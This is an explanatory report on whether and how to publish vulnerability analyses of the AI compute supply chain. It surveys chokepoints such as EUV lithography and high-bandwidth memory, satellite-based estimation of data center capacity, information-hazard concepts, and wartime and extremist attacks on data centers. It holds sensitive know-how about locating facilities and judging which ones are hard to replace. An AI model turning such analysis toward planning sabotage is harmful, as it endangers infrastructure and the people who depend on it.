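# Disclosure norms for publishing vulnerability analyses of AI compute supply chains

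## What does a vulnerability analysis of AI compute contain, and why is publishing one contested?

The AI compute supply chain is the network of firms, machines, materials, factories, data centers and power supplies that produces and runs the chips used for artificial intelligence ("compute" means computing power). A vulnerability analysis is a study of where a system would fail, or where someone could easily disrupt it, and how serious the result would be. Economists, think tanks and AI governance researchers have written many such studies of AI compute, mainly because a few firms in a few countries perform several of the steps that everything else depends on. Governments can use these studies to decide which industries to subsidize, which facilities to protect and which exports to block. Publishing them is contested because saboteurs can read them too. Disclosure norms are a research community's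 expectations about what its members publish, in how much detail, to which readers and when.

### From chip design to the power supply

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows an AI accelerator, a chip specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, from its specification to its use in a data center. The first step is design, done by Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies, most of which own no chip factory. Their engineers lay out and check billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

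A fabrication plant, or "fab", then prints the design onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Printing the finest patterns takes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, along with very pure gases and chemicals. Marciniak cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

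A processor needs fast access to data, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into a single unit. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the packages on boards and build them into servers and racks. Other firms supply the networking equipment, and a cloud company or data center operator installs everything.

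The last item is electricity. Marciniak uses an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers of all kinds consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The supply problem is mostly local, since a country can generate plenty of power while one region lacks the lines to deliver it.

### Why some steps have so few suppliers

The main reasons are cost and time. CNAS reports that a new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Its owner has to commit billions of dollars before knowing whether demand will last. Memory makers have misjudged demand so often that only three significant producers remain, down from more than 20 in the 1990s. The survivors are cautious, and both they and TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although spending on AI chips was already surging. By 2026 chip production had replaced electricity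 as the tightest limit on how fast AI companies could expand. In October 2026 ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, posted record sales and warned that it could not keep up with AI demand (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand*, 2026). Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes the small number of leading firms to rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how.

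A chokepoint is a supply chain step that few suppliers can perform, so whoever controls or disrupts it affects everything after it. Khan used the word for the inputs that China needed for advanced chips and could at the time get only from the United States and its allies. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that the term has no clear definition and that policymakers built on the idea without testing it.

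The complaint has some force, because people use the word for two different things. A bottleneck is whatever is scarcest this year, which changes: packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2023, but the shortage had eased by 2026. A chokepoint lacks substitutes, whether or not it is currently scarce. Market share is only a rough guide to whether something is a chokepoint. Marciniak also considers switching costs, inventories, the time a factory needs to approve a new supplier's product, and the time needed to build new capacity. A firm with 90 percent of a market is a weak chokepoint if its customers could switch suppliers in a month.

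### Four kinds of analysis

Maps of market concentration are the most familiar sort. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each layer of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use. It sums the squares of the suppliers' market shares $s_i$:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Cloud computing scores 1,410, or about seven equal firms, which is below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for highly concentrated markets. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, or about 2.4 firms, and EUV lithography, a monopoly, scores 10,000.

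Akimitsu then asks how such concentration could hurt. If a material makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about a tenth of a percent more expensive. But if nobody can deliver the material, the chip can't be made at any price. The danger is therefore losing the input, whether through an export ban or an explosion. China has already restricted exports of gallium, a metal of which it produces about 99 percent, by requiring export licenses in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024.

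Other researchers compile databases of facilities, with their locations and capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, runs an open one for large AI data centers. Its staff combine satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much computing each site can hold, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They estimate that the database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the database is meant to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, also cited unequal access to data, saying in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have proprietary data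 and most other people do not.

Security assessments examine a class of facilities and the threats to it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens a series on American-linked data centers abroad, prompted in part by Iranian drone strikes on cloud facilities in March 2026. It covers theft of trade secrets, sabotage, covert access, the legal powers of host governments, long-term dependence on those governments and physical exposure. It discusses these as general risks of building overseas and does not rate individual facilities. Recommendations can also be general. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes baseline standards for data centers that house sensitive AI projects, covering access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware.

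Strategic studies examine what a disruption would achieve, and for whom. A chapter from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that if the United States and its allies depended less on China for semiconductors, Beijing would lose a means of coercion and might become less confident that it could weather supply shocks after attacking Taiwan. Evidence for such reasoning often comes from accidental disruptions. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters at suppliers impose large losses on their customers when the input is specific and hard to replace, and Carvalho and colleagues (2021), who traced the effects of the 2011 Japanese earthquake through supplier links and found a sizeable effect on the whole economy.

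Real publications mix these types, which matters for disclosure because any one type alone leaves a would-be attacker with most of the work still to do. A concentration map identifies an industry, a database adds locations, a security assessment shows how exposed they are, and a strategic study adds a motive for attacking them.

### One fact, two uses

Sastry and colleagues (2024), whom Akimitsu cites, argue that governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through its other ingredients, for four reasons. Compute is detectable because large data centers are hard to hide, excludable because suppliers can refuse to sell it, and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. These properties also help a saboteur, whose aim is to deny somebody access, because large targets are easy to find, access can be cut off, the damage is easy to estimate, and there are few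 places to hit.

Export controls show the overlap. An early CSET study named lithography equipment as a key constraint on Chinese production of leading-edge chips, and recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate controls on it. Those controls work only if no one else can supply the machines, which is also why losing the supplier would do so much damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, notes that export controls would lose leverage if advanced manufacturing spread to more firms and countries. Spreading production out, the obvious protection against sabotage, therefore weakens one of the main tools for governing AI. A government that wants both resilience and leverage has to decide how much of each to give up, and it can hardly do so without a public or private analysis of where the chokepoints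 are.

Treaty verification raises the same problem more sharply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one independent check on future international agreements about AI. It reports that company announcements did not always match the images, which is a good reason to want outside observers. But an inspector has to know where the large data centers are and roughly how much computing capacity they hold.

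The overlap is only partial, though. A trade official drafting an export rule needs to know who makes a machine and whether anyone else could, but not the plant's address, its layout or the state of its spare parts. A treaty inspector needs to know locations and capacity, but not weaknesses. An attack on a particular site would draw on practical detail that neither of them uses. This difference leaves room for norms about what detail to publish, not only whether to publish.

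### The terms of the dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. A vulnerability analysis can be hazardous even if it is accurate, and a more accurate one may well be more hazardous.

Uplift is the added ability to do harm that an attacker gains from a publication. It can be close to zero even when the subject sounds alarming. For example, reporting that only ASML makes EUV machines gives an attacker no uplift, because the business press regularly reports it already.

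Uplift depends heavily on how likely an attacker is to obtain the same information without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession" and name three routes to it: attackers can work the information out themselves, learn it from one another, or read it in another paper. They argue that authors should not use the third route to justify publishing. Every author could do the same, so they ask researchers to consider which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

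The aggregation effect is the hazard created when someone collects, compares and ranks facts that are individually harmless. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) is a benign example from European industrial policy. The project used a language model to extract and score every risk and opportunity the model found in annual reports, regulatory filings and similar public documents from five companies. It produced 76,207 scored items, of which 92.6 percent passed an independent validity check, and ranked lists to help an industry alliance choose where Europe should act. The dominant risk across the companies, trade restrictions, was already well known, but none of the source documents contained the ranking.

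The same project complicates the argument from aggregation. Salkić and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to replace weeks of an analyst's work. If anyone with a modest budget can compile the facts this way, withholding a compilation protects less than it once did. Judgment was harder to automate, as the automated ranking of risks agreed only moderately with the experts' ranking (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This suggests that an expert's selection and ordering may now be more sensitive than the compiled facts.

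Remedy time is how long defenders need to remove or reduce a weakness once they know of it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. The remedies for a chokepoint are stockpiles, second suppliers and new factories, some of which take years. Attackers can therefore use a warning about the supply chain long after defenders have heard it, but defenders also need the warning to start developing a second supplier.

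### The question, and what it leaves out

Whether researchers should publish a vulnerability analysis of AI compute depends on what they would disclose and how. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the effect of a disclosure changes with what knowledge its author shares, to whom and when. For supply chains, the level of detail also matters. An author can decide separately whether to publish the finding that an industry relies on one supplier, describe the consequences in general terms, give the supporting data only to people who can act on it, and release more once they have acted. Practice already varies. FAS notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies and does not make it public, while Epoch AI gives its database away. Selling access limits the number of readers but does little to control who they are.

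The question also differs from the older argument over secrecy about AI models and algorithms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and then released them in stages. Researchers were arguing about the release of a capability that OpenAI itself had built, whereas a supply chain analysis describes factories and data centers that belong to others, and its author usually cannot fix anything in them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their questions about attackers and defenders also apply to supply chains, but their judgment does not, because it rests largely on the difficulty of protecting social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, against AI systems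 that imitate people.

The two debates overlap on data center security. Brookings lists the theft of model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI system, among the risks of building data centers abroad. A study of how well a class of data centers protects weights is a vulnerability analysis of compute, but whether to publish the weights is a question for the debate about models.

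## Who attacks AI infrastructure, and how much do they depend on published analysis?

States at war have done nearly all the reported physical damage to AI infrastructure. Opponents of AI and of data centers have committed a few violent acts, mostly against people. Most of the data centers that states hit mainly ran ordinary cloud services, so the term "AI infrastructure" fits them only loosely. None of the cases involved a chip factory or a maker of chipmaking machines, which are the usual subjects of chokepoint studies.

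### Data centers as wartime targets

On March 1, 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Payment, banking and consumer services failed across the region. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against the public cloud, meaning computing that companies rent to any customer.

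AWS acknowledged in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Insuring such sites in the Gulf now costs more, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran has threatened by name. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

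After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Revolutionary Guard considered "legitimate targets", including the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The list was probably more a threat than a plan based on research, because it named some of the best-known technology companies in the world and appeared after the drones had struck.

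RUSI thinks Iran chose the data centers deliberately and offers three overlapping motives: harming the Gulf states and the United States, damaging or learning about military computing, and disrupting daily life. For the first and third, Iran needed only to find a large building with an American owner. For the second, it would have needed to know whose work the machines were doing, and RUSI considers it highly unlikely that it knew. The Revolutionary Guard told state media that the strikes were meant to find out what part the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. A public map of data centers would not have shown whose work each site was doing, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or of where they host each client's work, and they can move that work between sites.

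The other cases come from the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data center in occupied Prymorsk that Ukraine's military said supported Russian forces, according to Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* (2026). In late September Russia began systematic strikes on Ukrainian data centers, which its Defense Ministry called a "forced digital detox". By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

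Ukraine retaliated within days against Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, taxis, payments and a cloud business. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's six data centers. Two stopped operating and the third lost part of its equipment. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that some people could not access their money, apps that diabetics use to monitor their glucose failed, and customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, notes that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to Russia's biggest businesses for months but had not previously included their data centers in that campaign. Ukraine next attacked a site under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

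Any harm to AI was a side effect here, though it could be serious for Russia. The three Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, and on October 12 Meduza still could not say whether they had survived. They run on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a further setback for Russian AI and almost no effect on the global race. Its article links to Yandex's own blog for the supercomputers' location, so finding them did not require outside analysis.

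### Protest, threats and violence

Most opposition to data centers is lawful and should not be counted as part of the threat. It has also had a larger effect than any violence by opponents of AI. By the end of 2025, the research firm Data Center Watch had found hundreds of local groups active in 42 US states, and it estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between March and June of that year. After the town council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data center, residents voted out every incumbent who stood for reelection.

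As of September 2025, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), a column from a risk-intelligence firm, reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. The most damaging act by protesters had little to do with AI. The Soufan Center (2025), a nonpartisan group that studies political violence, reported that demonstrators protesting corruption, inequality and unemployment in Nepal set fire to a data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access nationwide.

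Two attacks in April 2026 were clearly about AI. On April 6 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He was carrying a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He had written that AI would probably cause human extinction. A court has yet to rule on the charges.

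Later incidents are harder to classify. In June prosecutors charged five people with plotting to attack a martial-arts event at the White House. The group's grievances included data centers' water use, but also government corruption and US support for Israel. A Michigan township treasurer resigned in May, citing death threats over a data center project, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

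Online threats are far more common than attacks, and they have different targets. In The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the most common threat researchers found was sabotage of planned or operating data centers, but both attacks in the previous month had targeted people. The researchers described violent comments as few but increasing. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts, a small fraction of the whole discussion, and cautions that two incidents do not amount to a movement.

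ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 extremist attacks and foiled plots of every kind in the United States in 2025. Attacks on infrastructure are less common. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026) lists 194 attacks and foiled plots against US infrastructure and related industrial sites between 1970 and mid-2025, or about three and a half a year. Environmental and animal-rights extremists accounted for 142. The other 52 came from far-right and anti-government extremists, including "accelerationists", who hope to hasten the collapse of society. The far right accounted for 31 of the 38 cases since 2020. Humpal warns that open sources undercount incidents and that foiled plots from recent decades are much better documented than those from the 1970s.

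Humpal has no anti-AI category, so his figures cannot show how common such attacks will become. They do show that sabotage has moved from one cause to another, and it could move to opposition to AI. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

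### What limits each kind of attacker

An attacker needs information, means, skill and the will to act. A published analysis directly supplies only information, so it matters most to attackers who lack that but have the other three.

States depend least on published analysis. Iran, Russia and Ukraine had the drones and crews for attacks, and they were at war. In peacetime, most governments that could destroy a foreign data center refrain because they fear the response. Some strategists want to use threats of sabotage to deter a reckless race in AI. A state with its own satellites and agents gains very little from a public map. One with poorer reconnaissance gains somewhat more, although a large data center is hard to hide from anyone.

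The Gulf case suggests an exception. Iran apparently did not know what the buildings were used for, and could have learned it from a study that tied named sites to military work or to the most valuable AI projects. Information about a site's use could sometimes protect it, because the laws of war forbid attacks on purely civilian infrastructure. Evidence that a data center does no military work would matter to an attacker who cares about the law. RUSI notes that most governments also do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud facilities.

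Organized groups can usually do their own reconnaissance. The Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, which carried out much of the sabotage in Humpal's data, watched their targets before attacking. They chose targets for what they stood for, such as a ski resort expanding into lynx habitat or a laboratory that used animals. A ranking of what would be hardest to replace would have been irrelevant to that choice. They mostly struck empty buildings because they did not want to kill anyone. Their activity fell sharply after the FBI broke up the core network between 2004 and 2008, though Humpal says it is difficult to prove that deterrence caused the fall.

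Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, argues in the lead article of CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, that people who believe AI threatens human survival may pick targets to slow its development, not merely to protest against it. Of all non-state attackers, those with this aim would find a study of chokepoints most useful, and they are the strongest reason for AI researchers to worry about what they publish. So far such attackers are theoretical, and Veilleux-Lepage says his framework does not predict whether or when this violence will occur. The one suspect with this apparent motive went to a house and an office. He had once joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack.

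An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that easier access to open information therefore helps lone attackers and small cells the most. The article is about AI tools that answer practical questions, and its argument only partly applies to supply chain research. A chatbot that explains how to do something supplies the skill that lone attackers most often lack, but a table of market shares or a list of data centers does not.

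The person who shot at Gibson's house needed to know only how a local politician had voted, and Altman is the best-known person in the industry. A ranked list of critical facilities could still steer a lone attacker from symbolic targets like these to one whose loss would affect many others. How often an attacker who used the list would succeed probably depends more on guards and fences than on the list itself.

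The San Francisco suspect's list of addresses deserves more attention in debates about disclosure. Published accounts do not report who compiled it or from what sources, and The Soufan Center calls the addresses "purported". If he assembled it from public records, he produced the aggregation effect himself by combining public facts about people. Of the details a study of AI compute might include, the names and whereabouts of individuals have the clearest link to past violence, and policy readers almost never need them.

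Insiders need published research least. They have access to the site and know its routines, so they lack only the will to attack. In April 2026, according to federal prosecutors, a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, set fire to the distribution center where he worked because of a grievance over pay. The damage came to an estimated $500 million. The case is unrelated to AI, but Veilleux-Lepage treats it as a pattern that a worker displaced by automation might follow. He also considers a disillusioned AI researcher who turns to sabotage, but reports no documented case of one committing or planning violence. Leaking is more familiar among insiders who lose faith in their institutions. A leak about a facility could contain details that outside analysts would never find in satellite images and permits.

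### Has anyone traced an attack to a published analysis?

No one has publicly linked the choice of targets in the Gulf, Ukrainian and Russian strikes or the April attacks to any published vulnerability analysis. RUSI, the Council on Foreign Relations, Meduza and Benson do not make this link in their accounts of the strikes, and neither do Veilleux-Lepage or the Soufan Center in their accounts of the April attacks.

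This is weak evidence that publication is safe. The record contains about seven attacks or campaigns: the Gulf strikes, the Prymorsk strike, the Russian campaign, Ukraine's October campaign, the Nepal fire and the two American attacks of April 2026. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of such attacks draws on published analysis, and that investigators notice and report the connection with probability $d$. Treating the seven as independent, the chance of hearing about no connection at all is

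$$(1 - dp)^7$$

Even if investigators always noticed ($d = 1$), this chance would stay above 5 percent until $p$ reached about 35 percent. If they noticed half the time, $p$ could be as high as 70 percent. The true value of $p$ is probably far lower, judging by what the attackers appear to have needed. The absence of a traced case adds little evidence for this.

The real value of $d$ may be well below one half. Armies do not explain how they choose targets, the American prosecutions are unfinished, and some of the relevant material is restricted. For example, WaterISAC's notice to American water utilities on *CTC Sentinel* (2026) lists a police intelligence center's report about the use of AI tools to map critical infrastructure. The title is public, but only approved recipients may read the report.

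Evidence that publication causes attacks is just as thin. The best evidence comes from attacks on the power grid. Humpal describes neo-Nazi networks that circulated guides to attacking electrical equipment, and an unsolved 2013 attack that later attackers used as a template. Some saboteurs do therefore copy what they read, but in these cases they read their own movement's instructions and accounts of an earlier crime. Neither is much like a think tank's study of market concentration, and Humpal does not report that any attacker used one.

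The two gaps in the evidence matter more for some kinds of detail than for others. If an author leaves out people's addresses, or the link between a named building and a military customer, readers concerned with subsidies or export rules lose almost nothing, even if it turns out that no attacker would have used those details. Withholding the finding that an industry depends on one supplier deprives these readers of much more and, on the present record, protects hardly anyone, since none of the known attackers seems to have needed it.

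## What has public analysis of AI compute done for governance and protection?

People have used public studies of AI compute mainly to restrict exports, check what companies build, propose limits on AI, and argue for better protection of data centers. Only export restrictions have become national policy in several countries. The other uses have produced one notable local enforcement case and many proposals. Together, these four uses are the best argument for publishing, and they show how much detail governance has needed.

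### Export controls

Khan's 2021 brief and CSET's related work on lithography gave policymakers a public argument for controlling the machines that make chips as well as the chips. By 2026 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were all restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether the Dutch and Japanese rules were strict enough.

It is hard to tell how much credit the studies deserve, because the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, so officials knew about the best-known chokepoint before the brief appeared. A better argument for publication is that these export controls depend on allies, and a secret American study can't persuade a foreign parliament or the companies that would lose sales.

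The same reasoning now underlies a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act. Its Senate sponsors want to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that those adversaries cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office. The main companies affected would be ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains. The bill would also prevent any later administration from lifting existing American controls on its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

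In April 2026, a House committee took up the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give federal agencies 90 days to identify the key chokepoint equipment and require them to repeat the review every year for five years. The agencies would also have to decide how to determine whether any "country of concern", such as China, makes a comparable machine in high volume. This would turn the idea of a chokepoint into a legal test. If allies had not adopted equivalent controls after 240 days, with one possible extension, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment.

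Applying that test requires no details about a supplier's plant. The agencies would also have to list advanced chip factories in countries of concern so that exporters know which customers they may not supply, and the list would need only each factory's name and owner. The resulting regulations would be public, but the bill would let companies submit information in confidence and let the agencies put supporting analysis in a classified annex. This is a form of tiered access, which publishes the conclusions and gives sensitive details only to vetted readers.

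In early December 2026 the Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress to object to the MATCH Act. It argued that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch legislators could contest the bill because the reasoning behind it is public. If the case for controls rested on a classified list, the people who bear much of the cost would have little basis for challenging it.

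### Checking what companies build

Companies announce data centers well before they finish them, and Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub lets outsiders check their progress. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its estimated coverage has roughly tripled since.

Epoch AI's staff find data centers through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, and sometimes come across one while studying another. They rank candidates mostly by computing capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States. They add a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

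Next they study satellite images. Free, coarse images show when land was cleared and roofs were built, and the staff buy sharper ones to examine equipment. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most have large cooling units outdoors, which helps distinguish them from warehouses. Local permits add information that images lack. An air-quality permit normally covers a site's backup generators, and their total capacity is a rough guide to how much power the company expects to use.

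The capacity estimate goes from cooling to power to chips. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from visible features such as the number and width of its fans. The staff count the units and calculate

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

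IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from estimates of what its owner was buying at the time. Then

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and network overhead}}$$

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would hold about 57,000 chips, assuming an overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for some servers.

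The errors can be large. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of 41,000 to 80,000 chips in this example. In two cases where staff learned a site's real cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right. Compared with less direct evidence, its predictions ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because staff had tuned it partly on the same reference data.

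The best-known mistake concerned Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI applied its formula for evaporative cooling towers to units that were actually air-cooled condensers, and got 1.5 gigawatts. Its staff could spot the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might well miss a smaller error of the same kind. They compare several sources where they can. For one OpenAI site in Texas, six estimates of the power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

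The hub also misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, and the cooling formula does not work on Amazon's standard buildings. It often cannot show which AI company is renting the machines, because those contracts are frequently secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' study examined how far satellite images can be trusted, using two sites. Its author had worked on the Epoch AI hub, so the study was not an independent audit. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave a date of December 2026 for the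 initial phase.

The other site, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Outside observation changed what happened there. In 2024 officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane chartered to observe the site showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. FAS argues that satellite images could have been used instead of the aerial photographs.

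Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number and type of chips. FAS agrees that the images can't show the chips inside a building, but recommends them for following construction and roughly estimating capacity. It doubts that images alone are a practical way to find data centers whose locations are unknown. An observer therefore usually needs a published address, or a lead from a permit or news report, before the images become useful.

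Governments with their own satellites could do much of this in secret. Publication matters more to residents, journalists and smaller states, and to any international body that would need evidence all its members could inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a satellite imagery team for nuclear safeguards, which FAS cites as a precedent. No international agreement yet limits AI computing capacity, so this use remains a proposal.

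### Proposals to stop AI through its hardware

Some people want governments to use the concentration of the supply chain to halt AI altogether. In April 2026 David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that governments agree to dismantle the compute supply chain by getting rid of advanced AI chips and closing the factories that make them. Governments would check one another's compliance, buy out the companies, and pay people to hand in undeclared chips. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring other countries along. Governments might also have to watch former industry workers in case they restarted the industry in secret, but he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

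He considers this better than either letting dangerous AI spread or having governments monitor everyone to contain it. He says waiting makes the plan less effective, because chipmaking technology spreads and more chips accumulate. He also fears that governments caught off guard by an AI disaster would resort to bombing data centers.

The factual basis for the plan takes up about a paragraph and was already known. A few companies, mostly in the United States or allied countries, dominate chipmaking, and large data centers are hard to hide. Carrying out the plan would require a detailed inventory of chips and factories, but the governments would compile it themselves, using legal powers to demand records.

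One step in the argument comes close to what a saboteur would want to know. A halt lasts only until someone rebuilds the industry, so its supporters have to explain why rebuilding would be hard. Krueger explains in general terms that the know-how is spread across a whole company, so no single employee has all of it. He can make this point without identifying the part that would take longest to replace.

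A more serious worry is that the essay could motivate an attack. Someone who accepts that the chips should not exist, and despairs of an international agreement, might decide to destroy them. An attack would not accomplish what Krueger proposes, because other countries could continue and the owners could rebuild. But leaving out technical detail does not address the motive. Any risk from the essay comes from its conclusion, which has to be stated for anyone to debate a lawful halt.

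### The campaign for critical infrastructure status

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The federal government groups these systems into 16 sectors, each with at least one agency responsible for helping companies manage risks. Data centers fall partly under information technology and partly under communications.

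American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes making AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026) proposes a sector for AI as a whole, including model developers and chipmakers. Under that proposal, the president would assign the sector a lead agency, companies would have to report serious cyber incidents, and intelligence agencies would assess threats and share what they could with industry. Rajic's *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (2026) urges policymakers to consider protecting data center buildings.

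The public case for these measures has drawn heavily on general facts. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April that three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. He also described an accidental failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 that disrupted banks, an airline and payment apps for less than a day, and argued that sabotage would have been worse. He wanted a separate sector for space systems, but for data centers he asked Congress to make the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explain where they fit in the existing sectors. In May, Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced a bill for a data center security strategy, pointing to the more than 4,000 data centers in the country and to constituents who live within 100 feet of one (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, *Rep.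 Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, 2026).

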